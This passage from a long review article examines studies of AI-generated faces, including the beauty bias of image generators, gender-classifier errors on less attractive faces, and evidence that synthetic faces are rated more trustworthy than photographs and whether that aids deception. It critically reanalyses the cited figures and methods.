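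To measure attractiveness independently of the generator, Gulati also trained a network on the human ratings from the filter study and used it to classify the synthetic faces as unattractive (0), neutral (1) or attractive (2). The average score rose from 0.50 for "unintelligent" to 0.78 for "intelligent", from 0.49 for "unsociable" to 0.68 for "sociable", and from 0.54 for "unhappy" to 0.98 for "happy". The smallest rise was from 0.70 for "untrustworthy" to 0.86 for "trustworthy". Even the faces with good traits averaged slightly below neutral, so the gaps came more from bad traits making faces unattractive than from good traits making them attractive.

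This supports the halo, but a network trained on 924 portraits is a rough substitute for human judges. Its examples of attractive faces were the portraits rated in the top quarter, and most of these had probably been beautified, so it may have learned to recognise smooth skin.

### From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 3.5

Stable Diffusion 3.5 treats men and women more differently than version 2.1 does. In version 2.1, faces generated without a trait in the prompt tended to be closer to the "unattractive" faces. In version 3.5, women's faces generated this way were closer to the "attractive" ones, but according to CLIP, men's were not. Doh and colleagues call this a default beautification of women. They also found that version 3.5 generated younger people than version 2.1 and that its "unhappy" women looked older and less groomed as well as sad.

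The default faces being closer to "attractive" doesn't necessarily mean that they became more attractive, because the two reference sets also changed between versions. In the comparison of 27 generators, faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium scored almost equally far above photographs on the automated measures, by an average of 0.94 and 0.98 standard deviations. That study used different prompts, so its results don't refute the finding about women, but they don't suggest a general increase in beauty.

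### Gender classifiers

In both studies, Doh's team also tested whether other software handles the less attractive faces worse. They ran the pictures through three programs that label a face as male or female (InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace) and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt. The programs made few mistakes with men. DeepFace labelled at least 98.5% of them correctly whatever the trait, and FairFace at least 99.7% in the larger study.

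For women, the results depended strongly on the trait. With faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace recognised 68.7% of "happy" women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. InsightFace's rate fell from 84.8% to 28.5%, while FairFace's never dropped below 91.3%. With faces from version 3.5, InsightFace recognised only 12.3% of "unhappy" women overall and 1.0% of "unhappy" Black women.

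Nobody checked the pictures, so the generator may have caused some of these errors. If it drew a man when asked for an unhappy woman, a classifier that labeled the picture "male" was right. FairFace's high scores suggest that this was uncommon and that the other two programs caused most of the errors.

Attractiveness is probably not the main cause of the gender-classification errors. If it were, "unattractive" women should have been the hardest to recognise as women, but in the 2025 study by Doh and colleagues, InsightFace labelled 73.0% of them correctly, compared with 28.5% of "unhappy" women from the same generator. A frown, older skin or a lack of make-up fits the errors better. Earlier research cited in the study found that gender classifiers rely heavily on eye and lip make-up to identify women.

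## Are AI-generated faces rated more trustworthy than real ones?

In two experiments published since 2022, volunteers rated synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than photographs of real people. The gap was about a third of a point on a 7-point scale for faces from a GAN, and two thirds of a point for faces from a diffusion model. Both experiments drew on the same 400 photographs, and two researchers worked on both, so the evidence is narrower than the large number of ratings suggests. Faces made with older graphics software were rated less trustworthy than real ones, at least by young adults.

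### Computer-made faces before GANs

Before image generators could produce photorealistic people, psychologists made artificial faces with graphics software. Balas and Pacella reported in 2017 that participants trusted these faces less than real ones. They suspected that people treat artificial faces as an out-group, or people unlike themselves, according to Alberts and Castel (2025) in *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*. Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, add that making faces artificial could also change which of two people looked more trustworthy. Balas, Tupa and Pacella (2018), in *Measuring social variables in real and artificial faces*, extended the comparison to more personality judgements, because people who misread artificial faces might also misread virtual characters.

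Alberts and Castel found in their own experiment that the distrust can be large. They used artificial faces that Balas and Pacella had made by running portraits from the Chicago Face Database through the program FaceGen. The participants were 96 students in Los Angeles and 96 older adults, aged 54 to 81. Each saw 36 faces, half of them real, and rated how trustworthy each face looked on a scale from 0 to 10. After being told that some of the people had committed a scam, they rated all the faces again.

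Over both rounds, the students rated the real faces 4.97 on average and the artificial ones 3.83. The older adults rated the real faces 5.39 and the artificial ones 5.14, a difference that was not statistically significant. Age may not explain this contrast, because the students took part for course credit while the older adults were paid volunteers from an online panel.

FaceGen's pictures look like computer graphics, so these results are weak evidence about faces that look like photographs. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) links the later rise in trust to better technology.

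### Nightingale and Farid's experiment

The best-known evidence that AI-generated faces are rated more trustworthy comes from Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They used StyleGAN2 to generate 400 faces that varied in gender, age and race, and matched each with a similar-looking real photograph. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they recruited 223 people to rate 128 faces each, one at a time and with no time limit, from 1 ("very untrustworthy") to 7 ("very trustworthy"). This produced 28,544 ratings, or about 36 for each of the 800 pictures.

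The synthetic faces received an average trustworthiness rating of 4.82, and the real faces 4.48. (*Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (2022), a conference abstract, mistakenly labels both figures "synthetic".) Both averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average the raters found the real faces mildly trustworthy and the synthetic faces slightly more so.

Nightingale and Farid report a test statistic of *t* = 14.6 and an effect size of *d* = 0.49. Because every rater saw both kinds of face, the test can use each rater's own gap, meaning their average score for synthetic faces minus their average for real ones:

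*t* = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √number of raters).

With an average gap of 0.34 and 223 raters, a *t* of 14.6 implies that the gaps' standard deviation was about 0.35. If the gaps followed a bell curve, roughly 84% of the raters scored the synthetic faces higher on average than the real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about 0.29 to 0.39, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect for these pictures.

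The test treats the raters as a sample but the pictures as fixed. Still, an unlucky draw of pictures is unlikely to explain the gap that Nightingale and Farid found. Even if the pictures' average scores had a standard deviation of a full point, the difference between two random sets of 400 would have a standard error of only about 0.07, a fifth of that gap.

### How small a third of a point is

The gap between the average trustworthiness ratings of synthetic and real faces is less than 6% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. If the averages had been equal, raising the ratings of one synthetic face in three by a single point would have produced the same gap. Nightingale and Farid describe the synthetic faces as 7.7% more trustworthy, but that percentage depends on the number the scale starts at. If the same seven answers had been numbered from 0 to 6, the difference would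 have been almost 10%.

The *d* of 0.49 was probably calculated from the raters' *average* scores rather than their single ratings. Dividing the 0.34-point difference by 0.49 gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and single ratings on a 7-point scale usually vary more than that. The distributions of these averages for real and synthetic faces would overlap by about 81%.

The spread of single ratings is more relevant for one person looking at one face. As a rough guide, single ratings in Alberts and Castel's data had a standard deviation of about 2.4 on a scale ten points wide, equivalent to 1.4 on Nightingale and Farid's scale, which is six points wide. With that spread, a gap of 0.34 is a *d* of only 0.24. The two distributions would overlap by about 90%, and a random rating of a synthetic face would be higher than a random rating of a real one about 57% of the time, counting ties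 as half, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

In Nightingale and Farid's study, a face's apparent gender affected trustworthiness ratings more than whether the face was real or AI-generated. Raters gave women an average of 4.94 and men 4.36, a gap of 0.58 points (*d* = 0.82). They also rated Black faces slightly above South Asian ones, but race otherwise made no difference.

### Faces from a diffusion model

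In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, including Nightingale and Farid, repeated the comparison and added a diffusion model. They made 400 new faces with Adobe Firefly, a commercial image generator, and reused the StyleGAN2 faces and real photographs from the 2022 experiment.

The researchers first asked 169 people to classify 96 faces as real or AI-generated. Participants were right 58.4% of the time and found the Firefly faces less photorealistic than the StyleGAN2 ones. A new group then rated 96 faces for trustworthiness on the same 7-point scale. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, the average ratings were 4.03 for real faces, 4.36 for StyleGAN2 and 4.70 for Firefly. The university says the study was published in the *Journal of Vision*.

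The Firefly faces therefore scored 0.67 points higher than the photographs, twice the lead of the StyleGAN2 faces. The university's account doesn't give the number of raters or the spread of their scores, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is. If the raters' averages varied as much as in 2022, 0.67 points would be a large effect, with a *d* of just under 1.

The gap between StyleGAN2 faces and photographs was 0.33 points, almost the same as the 0.34 in the first experiment. The repeat used new raters but the same pictures, so a fluke among the raters is very unlikely, but those 400 photographs could still be unusual in some way.

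Scores for real faces fell from 4.48 in the first experiment to 4.03 in the second, and scores for StyleGAN2 faces fell from 4.82 to 4.36, although the pictures came from the same sets. Perhaps the Firefly faces made the others look worse by comparison, or the second group of raters was harsher. Either way, Firefly's 4.70 can't be compared with the 4.82 that StyleGAN2 scored in 2022, because trustworthiness ratings are only meaningful within the experiment that produced them.

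More surprisingly, people trusted the less photorealistic synthetic faces more. If they trusted synthetic faces because they took them for photographs, the less photorealistic ones should have earned less trust. McGuire told the university that judgements of realism and trustworthiness may depend on different psychological mechanisms. If so, a generator's faces could become more trusted without becoming harder to detect.

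The paper's title implies a trend, but one GAN and one diffusion model are weak evidence of one. Volunteers in Alvero and colleagues' study found some generators' faces far more attractive than others', and trust may vary just as much. The Firefly faces are also older than many of today's generators, since the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024) described the classification experiment as already under way in June 2024.

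### The results side by side

The experiments used scales of different widths, so the last column of the table gives each gap as a share of the scale's range. A positive figure means raters trusted the artificial faces more.

| Experiment | Artificial faces | Real faces | Raters | Real average | Artificial average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberts and Castel | FaceGen | Chicago Face Database | 96 students | 4.97 | 3.83 | −11.4% |
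| Alberts and Castel | FaceGen | Chicago Face Database | 96 older adults | 5.39 | 5.14 | −2.5% (not significant) |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Flickr-Faces-HQ | 223 online workers | 4.48 | 4.82 | +5.7% |
| McGuire and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Flickr-Faces-HQ | A new group | 4.03 | 4.36 | +5.5% |
| McGuire and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | Flickr-Faces-HQ | The same new group | 4.03 | 4.70 | +11.2% |

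The students' distrust of FaceGen faces was about as strong as the preference for Firefly faces over photographs. The most likely reason the effects went in opposite directions is how the pictures look, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The Chicago portraits are standardised, whereas the Flickr photographs are ones people chose to share online. Alberts and Castel also showed only the face, while the other two teams showed the head and shoulders.

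The uncanny valley is the idea that people like artificial faces more as they become more human-like, find them unsettling when they are almost convincing, and accept them again once they are indistinguishable from real ones. Nightingale and Farid concluded that synthetic faces had passed through the valley. Firefly's faces don't fit this pattern neatly, because raters found them less realistic than StyleGAN2's but trusted them more.

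*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment from Munich that recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real faces and at faces generated by Stable Diffusion. Three components of the electrical response were the same for both, including one that grows with how much a picture matters to the viewer emotionally. Participants' eyes rested on the AI-generated faces for shorter spells. These measures are not trust ratings, and 30 people is a small sample for detecting a difference of a third of a scale point. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the ratings, but it is evidence against any strong emotional response to synthetic faces.

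The raters' backgrounds also limit what can be concluded from the figures. Neither Nightingale and Farid's abstract nor the university's account of the later work gives the countries where the raters lived. Ivory and Nightingale note that people tend to find faces of their own race more trustworthy, so a different panel could well rank the racial groups differently. This shouldn't create a gap between real and synthetic faces, because both sets had the same number of faces from each group, but it might change the size of the gap.

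### How the researchers chose the pictures

Nightingale and Farid matched each synthetic face with a real one from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a large collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They used a neural network to reduce every face to a list of numbers describing its appearance, then compared these numbers to find the photographs most similar to each synthetic face. From these they picked one by hand, avoiding clues such as a complicated background or other people in the frame.

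Nightingale and Farid matched the real and AI-generated faces on age, race, gender and overall appearance, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two random sets. Raters trusted women so much more than men that an uneven gender split could have distorted the result, but each set was half women and half men. Matched faces can still differ in expression, make-up or lighting.

Choosing faces by hand leaves room for unconscious bias, since a researcher who expected synthetic faces to be rated more trustworthy might pick real faces that look less so. This is unlikely here because Nightingale and Farid used the same pictures to test whether people could spot synthetic faces. That test gave them a reason to avoid visual clues that would give the synthetic faces away, but no reason to favour untrustworthy-looking people. They also write that the trust result surprised them.

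The researchers also filtered the synthetic faces, removing those with obvious faults such as visible signs of artificial generation. They included 50 faces for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Black, East Asian, South Asian and White). Unfiltered StyleGAN2 output would have more flaws and probably a different mix of people, and its average trustworthiness rating could be lower.

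The more serious limitation is the choice of real photographs, which heavily affected the attractiveness advantage of generated faces and could affect trust in the same way. Both positive results used real photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. StyleGAN2's faces also scored higher than that collection on the Alvero team's two main measures of attractiveness, so the faces that people trusted more may well have been more attractive too.

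The problem is greater for the Firefly faces. McGuire and colleagues balanced them for gender and race, but Ivory and Nightingale's description of the images mentions no face-by-face matching with the photographs. Adobe trained Firefly on its own stock pictures and on openly licensed images. Stock agencies sell portraits of people who are meant to look pleasant and competent, and Firefly may reproduce that style. Some of the 0.67 points could then come from the difference in style between stock portraits and Flickr photographs, rather than from the faces being AI-generated.

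Researchers could test this by adding real stock portraits to the experiment. If these also scored about 4.7, the extra trust would come from the style of the photograph. If they scored close to 4.0, something in the synthetic faces themselves would explain it. Researchers would learn much more from an independent team running this test than from having the same 1,200 pictures rated again.

### What the raters knew

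Nightingale and Farid told their raters that the purpose was to assess how trustworthy faces look. Their description of this introduction mentions no warning that some of the faces were synthetic, and the raters probably didn't work this out for themselves. When 315 other people sorted the same pictures into real and synthetic, their accuracy was 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, reached only 59.0%. In the *AI Hyperrealism* experiments, people judged White AI-generated faces to be human more often than the faces of real White people.

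The ratings therefore reflect how the pictures look to someone with no reason to be suspicious. They don't show that people trust AI, or that they would trust a face after learning that a computer made it. A warning might well have changed the scores. *Are natural faces merely labelled as artificial trusted less?* (Liefooghe, Oliveira and Leisten, 2023) found that labelling real faces as artificial made people trust them less, but only if other faces in the same task were labelled real.

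Lancaster University's account doesn't cover what McGuire's trust raters knew about the faces, but suspicion is a poor explanation for their scores. The Firefly faces were the less photorealistic of the two synthetic sets, yet raters gave them the highest trust scores. Raters who were looking for fakes and trusted them less should have marked those faces down the most.

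## Why might a synthetic face look more trustworthy?

The most popular explanation is that synthetic faces are closer to the average face, and people trust average faces. A direct test found this pattern in some groups of faces but not in others. Averageness probably accounts for less than half of the trust gap for StyleGAN2 faces and only about a tenth of the larger gap for Firefly faces. Attractiveness is the obvious alternative, but it is harder to assess because the real and synthetic faces in the trust experiments differed in attractiveness. Smiles, flattering photography and how real the faces look are other possible explanations.

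### Faces as points around an average

Face-space is a psychological theory in which every face is a point, positioned by how much its features differ from an average face at the centre. Most faces differ only a little, so the points cluster around the centre and thin out towards the edges. A face at the edge has few neighbours and is easy to remember, while one near the centre is easy to confuse with others and can seem familiar to people who have never seen it. Familiar-looking faces tend to seem trustworthy, so the theory predicts that people will trust faces near the centre more.

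An image generator may favour the centre because its training pictures contain more typical features than unusual ones, and it learns the typical ones best. Many GANs also use a setting called the truncation trick, which gives up some variety for better image quality. StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into a code *w* that determines the face. Truncation moves this code towards the average code, w̄:

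new code = w̄ + ψ(*w* − w̄).

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, with ψ = 0.7 every code moves 30% closer to the average, and with ψ = 0 every picture shows the same face.

*AI-generated faces show lower morphological diversity than real faces do* (Boudníková and Kleisner, 2024) compared the shapes of 200 synthetic faces and 197 photographed ones, all of European men with neutral expressions. Half of the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2 and half from DALL·E 2, an early text-to-image generator. The synthetic faces varied about 27% less in shape and were more symmetrical. The researchers suggest that this makes them more average and therefore more trusted, but they collected no trust ratings. Synthetic faces can also resemble one another without being close to the average real face, and in this study the average synthetic face did differ in shape from the average real one.

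### Averageness as a predictor of trust

Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured distance from the real average directly. They used the 1,200 pictures from McGuire's experiment. Software marked 478 landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The researchers then shifted, resized and rotated the faces until they lined up, a method called Procrustes analysis. From the photographs they calculated eight average faces, one for each combination of gender and race. A face's distance from its group's average was

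*D* = √(sum of the squared distances between matching landmarks),

and its averageness was −*D*, so that a higher score means a more average face.

The mean score was −0.053 for photographs, −0.046 for StyleGAN2 and −0.047 for Firefly. Both kinds of synthetic face were therefore closer to the average real face than the photographs were, by roughly half a standard deviation. The method slightly favoured the photographs, because the average included them. The two generators didn't differ significantly. Diffusion models such as Firefly don't use truncation, so truncation can't be the only reason that synthetic faces are so average.

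The researchers then modelled each picture's average trustworthiness rating using its averageness, source, gender and race, and all their interactions. The table shows how many points the rating changed for each extra standard deviation of averageness. An asterisk marks slopes with *p* < 0.05, and the last row is the simple mean of the eight slopes above it.

| Faces | Photographs | StyleGAN2 | Firefly |
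|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.23* | 0.22 | 0.25* |
| East Asian women | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| South Asian women | 0.13 | 0.37* | 0.29* |
| White women | 0.18 | 0.66* | 0.20 |
| Black men | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.43* |
| East Asian men | −0.21* | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| South Asian men | −0.14 | 0.48* | −0.01 |
| White men | −0.04 | 0.24* | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

More average faces received significantly more trust in 10 of the 24 groups and significantly less in one. With 24 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result. After a Bonferroni correction, five slopes remain significant, all positive, for photographed Black men and four of the StyleGAN2 groups. The link between averageness and trust is therefore real for some faces but not all. It was most consistent for Black faces and absent for East Asian ones.

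The full model accounted for 41% of the variation in trust ratings, but that figure reflects source, gender and race as well as averageness. Gender alone had a large effect in the 2022 experiment. Ivory and Nightingale don't report how much a model without averageness would explain.

The slopes give a rough estimate of how much averageness contributes to the trust gap. StyleGAN2 faces were about 0.50 standard deviations more average than the photographs. Using the mean slope for StyleGAN2 faces, that difference would account for 0.50 × 0.29, or about 0.15 points of the 0.33-point gap. Using the mean slope for photographs, it would account for only 0.03 points. Firefly faces were 0.43 standard deviations more average than the photographs, which, using Firefly's own mean slope, would account for about 0.07 points of its 0.67-point gap. The two generators' faces were about equally average, but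 Firefly's trust gap was twice as large, so something other than face shape must have caused the difference between them.

This test covers only one kind of averageness. The landmarks leave out skin, hair, ears and clothing, and a smile changes the score by moving the landmarks around the mouth. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people with exceptional face-recognition skills were slightly better at spotting AI-generated faces, apparently because such faces look "hyper-average". But Ivory and Nightingale's averageness scores didn't predict whether people correctly classified a face as real or synthetic in any of the 24 groups. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that measured and perceived averageness may be different things. If so, ratings of how typical a face looks could predict trust better than landmarks do.

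### Attractiveness

If the attractiveness halo causes the trust gap, the gap should shrink when real and synthetic faces are equally attractive. Nightingale and Farid did not match their pictures on rated attractiveness, and McGuire's team reused those pictures, so neither result can separate a preference for synthetic faces from a preference for attractive ones.

In the second *AI Hyperrealism* experiment, 610 people rated 100 synthetic and 100 real White faces from the 2022 collection, each person judging one of 14 attributes. On average, they found the synthetic faces more attractive, more familiar and less distinctive. The researchers didn't mention AI and excluded anyone who guessed that some faces were synthetic, so suspicion is unlikely to have influenced the ratings. However, the 14 attributes did not include trustworthiness.

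*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* compares faces generated by StyleGAN2 with Flickr-Faces-HQ, the photographs StyleGAN2 learned from. This comparison helps to show where the extra attractiveness comes from. The generated faces scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on the two main automated measures and seem to score higher on the third too, although no people rated them. A generator that reproduced its training photographs faithfully would have shown no such gain. Preference training can't explain the gain either, because StyleGAN2 didn't learn from people's choices between pictures.

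A likely cause is that the generator pulls faces towards the average, since average faces tend to be attractive. Because faces probably become more average and more attractive at the same time, it is hard to tell which change might explain the added trust.

The halo seems too weak to explain the whole gap. Among the original portraits in the beauty-filter study, each extra point of attractiveness went with 0.20 extra points of trustworthiness. At that rate, StyleGAN2 faces would need to be about 1.7 points more attractive than the photographs to produce a gap of 0.33, and Firefly faces more than 3 points. An advantage of 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations is probably well under one point. Even the generator with the largest human-rated advantage in the study by Alvero and colleagues was only 2.06 points ahead of photographs. These figures are rough because the rate comes from different raters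 and different pictures.

A hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues provides similar evidence. One group of participants assessed eight job candidates with real faces, and another group saw the same written qualifications with AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. Earlier raters had scored the real faces 2.99 out of 7 for attractiveness and the generated ones 5.75. Despite this difference, participants rated the candidates with generated faces only 0.13 points more trustworthy (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.26). The qualifications probably made faces matter less than they do when people see only a face. Many participants may also have recognised the faces as synthetic, because other volunteers identified these eight as AI-generated 79% of the time.

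Ivory and Nightingale cite a 2015 study of real faces that gives a further reason for doubt. Carmel Sofer and colleagues found that typical-looking faces seemed more trustworthy, but that attractiveness had no similar relationship with trust. This seems to conflict with the beauty-filter study, in which trustworthiness rose with attractiveness. Both could be right if attractiveness increases trust only up to a point. People who were already attractive did not look significantly more trustworthy with the filter, so a very beautiful face may seem no more trustworthy than a pleasant, ordinary one.

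### Smiles, gender and flattering pictures

More frequent smiling does not explain why the synthetic faces were trusted more. People tend to trust smiling faces, but Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that 65.5% of the real faces in the 2022 pictures were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones. If a smile added a full point of trust, this difference would have favoured the real faces by about 0.07 points, and equalising the smiles would have widened the gap slightly.

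Boudníková and Kleisner nevertheless objected that the synthetic faces in that experiment looked "more smiley and generally more friendly". They gave no measurements, and the count contradicts them on the number of smiles. However, the count doesn't distinguish faint smiles from broad grins, so the synthetic faces could still have had warmer expressions. It also covers only the 2022 pictures. Firefly's faces may well have smiled more than the faces in the photographs, which could account for part of their larger lead.

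Raters trusted women more than men, but gender can't have caused the gap in trust between synthetic and photographed faces, because each set was half women and half men. The synthetic men and women could still have had more feminine features than the photographed ones. Ivory and Nightingale list femininity among the established cues to trustworthiness but did not include it in their model.

The synthetic pictures may also have been better portraits. The ranking experiment by Mannering and colleagues suggests that people struggle to judge the quality of a picture separately from the appeal of the face in it. The volunteers in *AI Hyperrealism* also rated image quality differently for the synthetic and real pictures.

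The two direct checks on picture quality found no effect. Ivory and Nightingale added measurements of how far the head was turned, how bright the picture was, and its gradients, which reflect how sharply the brightness changes across it. None significantly improved their model's predictions of trust. In the hiring experiment, a third group saw the same eight real faces after software had smoothed the skin and brightened the picture. These candidates seemed no more trustworthy than the unedited ones. But the retouching was mild, and neither check covers make-up, clothing or the pose of a professional portrait, so the style of the stock pictures Firefly learned from is still a plausible reason for its high scores.

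### Whether the face looks real

People might also trust synthetic faces because they mistake them for photographs. Telling people that a face is artificial can lower their trust in it, so this mistake could explain why they don't trust synthetic faces *less* than real ones. It could explain why they trust synthetic faces more only if those faces looked more real than actual photographs.

A synthetic face might look more trustworthy because it is attractive. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) showed 109 portraits to 150 people, five of whom they later excluded. Participants saw each face for half a second and rated its attractiveness, beauty, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers then told them that about half of the faces were AI-generated and asked them to judge which were real. Most participants called a large share of the faces fake, although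 all 109 were photographs of real people.

According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated*, men in the study were more likely to judge a face real the more attractive they found it, while women were more likely to do so if they found it either very attractive or very unattractive. The researchers did not alter how attractive the faces were, so some other feature of the attractive faces may have made them seem real.

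*AI Hyperrealism*, by contrast, found that people were less likely to judge an attractive face to be human when the other 13 attributes were held constant. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Half the faces in those experiments were synthetic, and the synthetic faces were more attractive, so attractiveness was a clue that a face was artificial. The analysis also separated attractiveness from facial proportions, and well-proportioned faces were much more likely to be judged human. Makowski's participants may have counted good proportions as part of attractiveness.

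Whichever result is right, realism is a poor explanation for the trust gap as a whole. McGuire's participants found Firefly's faces less realistic than StyleGAN2's but trusted them more. In the 2022 data, people judged 69.5% of White synthetic faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of White real faces. For other races the two figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. If looking more real than a photograph caused the extra trust, the trust gap should appear mainly among White faces, which researchers could check by calculating it separately for each race.

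### Tested and untested explanations

Researchers have directly tested whether averageness of shape predicts trust, and found that it does for only some groups of faces. The smile count and the equal gender split rule out smiling and gender as simple explanations for the 2022 result. The higher trust in Firefly's less realistic faces counts against realism as an explanation. Attractiveness, perceived typicality and the style of professional portraits all fit the data, but no one has directly tested whether any of them causes the gap.

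A first test of attractiveness would need no new volunteers. The same 200 White faces have trust ratings from Nightingale and Farid and attractiveness ratings from the *AI Hyperrealism* team, and both groups have shared their data. Researchers could fit

trust = β₀ + β₁ × synthetic + β₂ × attractiveness + error,

where "synthetic" is 1 for a generated face and 0 for a photograph. Without the attractiveness term, β₁ is simply the trust gap for these faces. If adding the term brought β₁ close to zero, the halo would be a strong candidate for the cause. If β₁ hardly changed, attractiveness could be ruled out as the main reason people trust these faces more.

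## Does a trusted synthetic face help someone deceive?

A trusted synthetic face may help a deceiver a little, but nobody appears to have measured that benefit on its own. The worry assumes that people rate synthetic faces as more trustworthy, that they act on this impression, and that deceivers gain from it. The rating experiments support only the first assumption. People treat trustworthy-looking strangers better when they have no other information, but the experiments showing this compared faces chosen to look very different. On social media, where people also see a job history and a message, the face seems to matter less.

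### Money

Researchers often measure trusting behaviour with an investment game. One player, the investor, decides how much money to hand to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, often by three, and the partner decides how much to give back. An investor who trusts the wrong partner loses money.

In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), 15 people each played 40 single-round games with 20 computer-made characters, each of which had a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version. Players invested an average of 61.91 out of a possible 100 virtual pounds in the trustworthy-looking versions, 42% more than the 43.69 they invested in the others. Thirteen of the 15 favoured the trustworthy-looking versions. In a larger experiment, *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, players also invested more in trustworthy-looking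 partners, whom they met only once and so could not judge by past conduct. According to *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, attractive and smiling partners also receive larger first investments. That fits a halo effect, although players may also take a smile as an offer to cooperate.

These games show that a face can change what people do with money. But both experiments compared trustworthy-looking faces with untrustworthy-looking ones, not synthetic faces with photographs. Suppose the two versions of each character were 3 points apart on a 7-point trustworthiness scale, and investments rose in proportion to the rating. StyleGAN2's lead of 0.34 points would then be worth

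18.22 × 0.34 ÷ 3 ≈ 2 pounds out of 100.

The 3 points are an assumption, so this is only an indication of scale.

### Advice and conformity

The face matters less when people can also check for themselves. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, animated, computer-made faces told participants which way a cloud of dots was moving while the participants watched the same dots. The faces' apparent trustworthiness had little effect on the participants' judgements.

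Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, compared synthetic faces with real ones directly. They used 50 GAN faces and 50 photographs, having picked the most realistic-looking of each. About 55 people saw each face for three seconds, followed by a dense cloud of letters and a number presented as that person's estimate of how many there were. Participants then gave their own estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers measured conformity as

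|participant's answer − number attributed to the face|,

so that 0 means the participant copied the number exactly.

In Tucciarelli and colleagues' preregistered test, participants conformed no more to synthetic faces than to real ones (*p* = 0.837), though the sample was small and the confidence interval is compatible with a modest difference in either direction. In an exploratory analysis, they conformed more to faces they had judged real three months earlier. This is weak evidence about trust, because the researchers had told participants that real people tried hard to be accurate, while the numbers shown with synthetic faces were random. Anyone who believed this had good reason to follow the faces they took for real. Participants were also less likely to copy the more attractive faces, the opposite of what a halo effect would produce.

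A follow-up experiment came closer to real deception, because half of its 232 participants did not know that any faces were synthetic. In this unwarned group, the odds of copying a number exactly were about 15% higher for each one-unit increase in the face's trustworthiness, as rated by other people. The warned group showed no such link and conformed less overall. The two groups also differed in how they treated synthetic faces compared with real ones (*p* = 0.025), but the researchers don't mention a significant preference for synthetic faces in either group when they describe the groups separately.

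Royal Holloway's publicity, *People’s trust of ‘fake faces’ could make them more susceptible* (2022), claimed more than the results supported. It stated that participants were likely to trust synthetic faces over real ones and that this made them more susceptible to misinformation. The registered test found no such preference, and guessing the number of letters on a screen is very different from believing false news.

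### Contact requests

Deceivers on social media often begin with a connection request. In *DeepPhish*, Mink, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 286 online workers to imagine that their company had just merged with another and that supposed new colleagues were contacting them on LinkedIn. Each participant judged three invented profiles. One had a real photograph and consistent text, and the other two each had a fault typical of AI-generated material, such as a distorted earring or a summary that contradicted the job history.

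Participants who had received no warning about fakes accepted 90% of the requests from consistent profiles and 79% to 85% of those from faulty ones. The lowest acceptance rate was 43%, when participants had been warned and the fault was easy to see. Participants accepted such requests readily, but these figures don't show that a synthetic face helps, since profiles with real photographs were accepted most often.

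A more informative kind of faulty profile combined ordinary text with a StyleGAN2 face that had no visible flaws but looked too young for the job. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants trusted these profiles 2 points less than those with real photographs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +2. StyleGAN2's lead in the rating experiments was nearly 6% of the scale, so an advantage of that size apparently did not carry over to complete profiles. Looking too young may have cancelled part of the advantage, although only one participant mentioned the faces' age.

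When participants explained their trust scores, 56% of the answers mentioned work experience and 18% the photograph. People can't always tell what has influenced them, so the photograph may have affected more scores than the 18% of answers that mentioned it. Some participants also gave reasons unrelated to the profile's details, such as feeling obliged to accept a colleague or thinking they had nothing to lose. Mink and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in a role-play than with their own accounts.

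### False news from an invented journalist

In *Does It Matter Who Said It?*, Ruffin, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fake profile makes a false message more convincing. They showed 417 Americans three false tweets about COVID-19, each first alone and then with the profile of its supposed author. The profile was a journalist's with a synthetic face, a health organisation's with a logo, or a crude fake with no picture and a badly written biography. Participants rated each tweet's accuracy from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like, share or reply to it.

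| Profile | Accuracy, tweet alone → with profile | Would engage, tweet alone → with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Health organisation, logo | 2.48 → 2.76 | 11.4% → 19.2% |
| Journalist, synthetic face | 2.47 → 2.57 | 14.2% → 17.3% |
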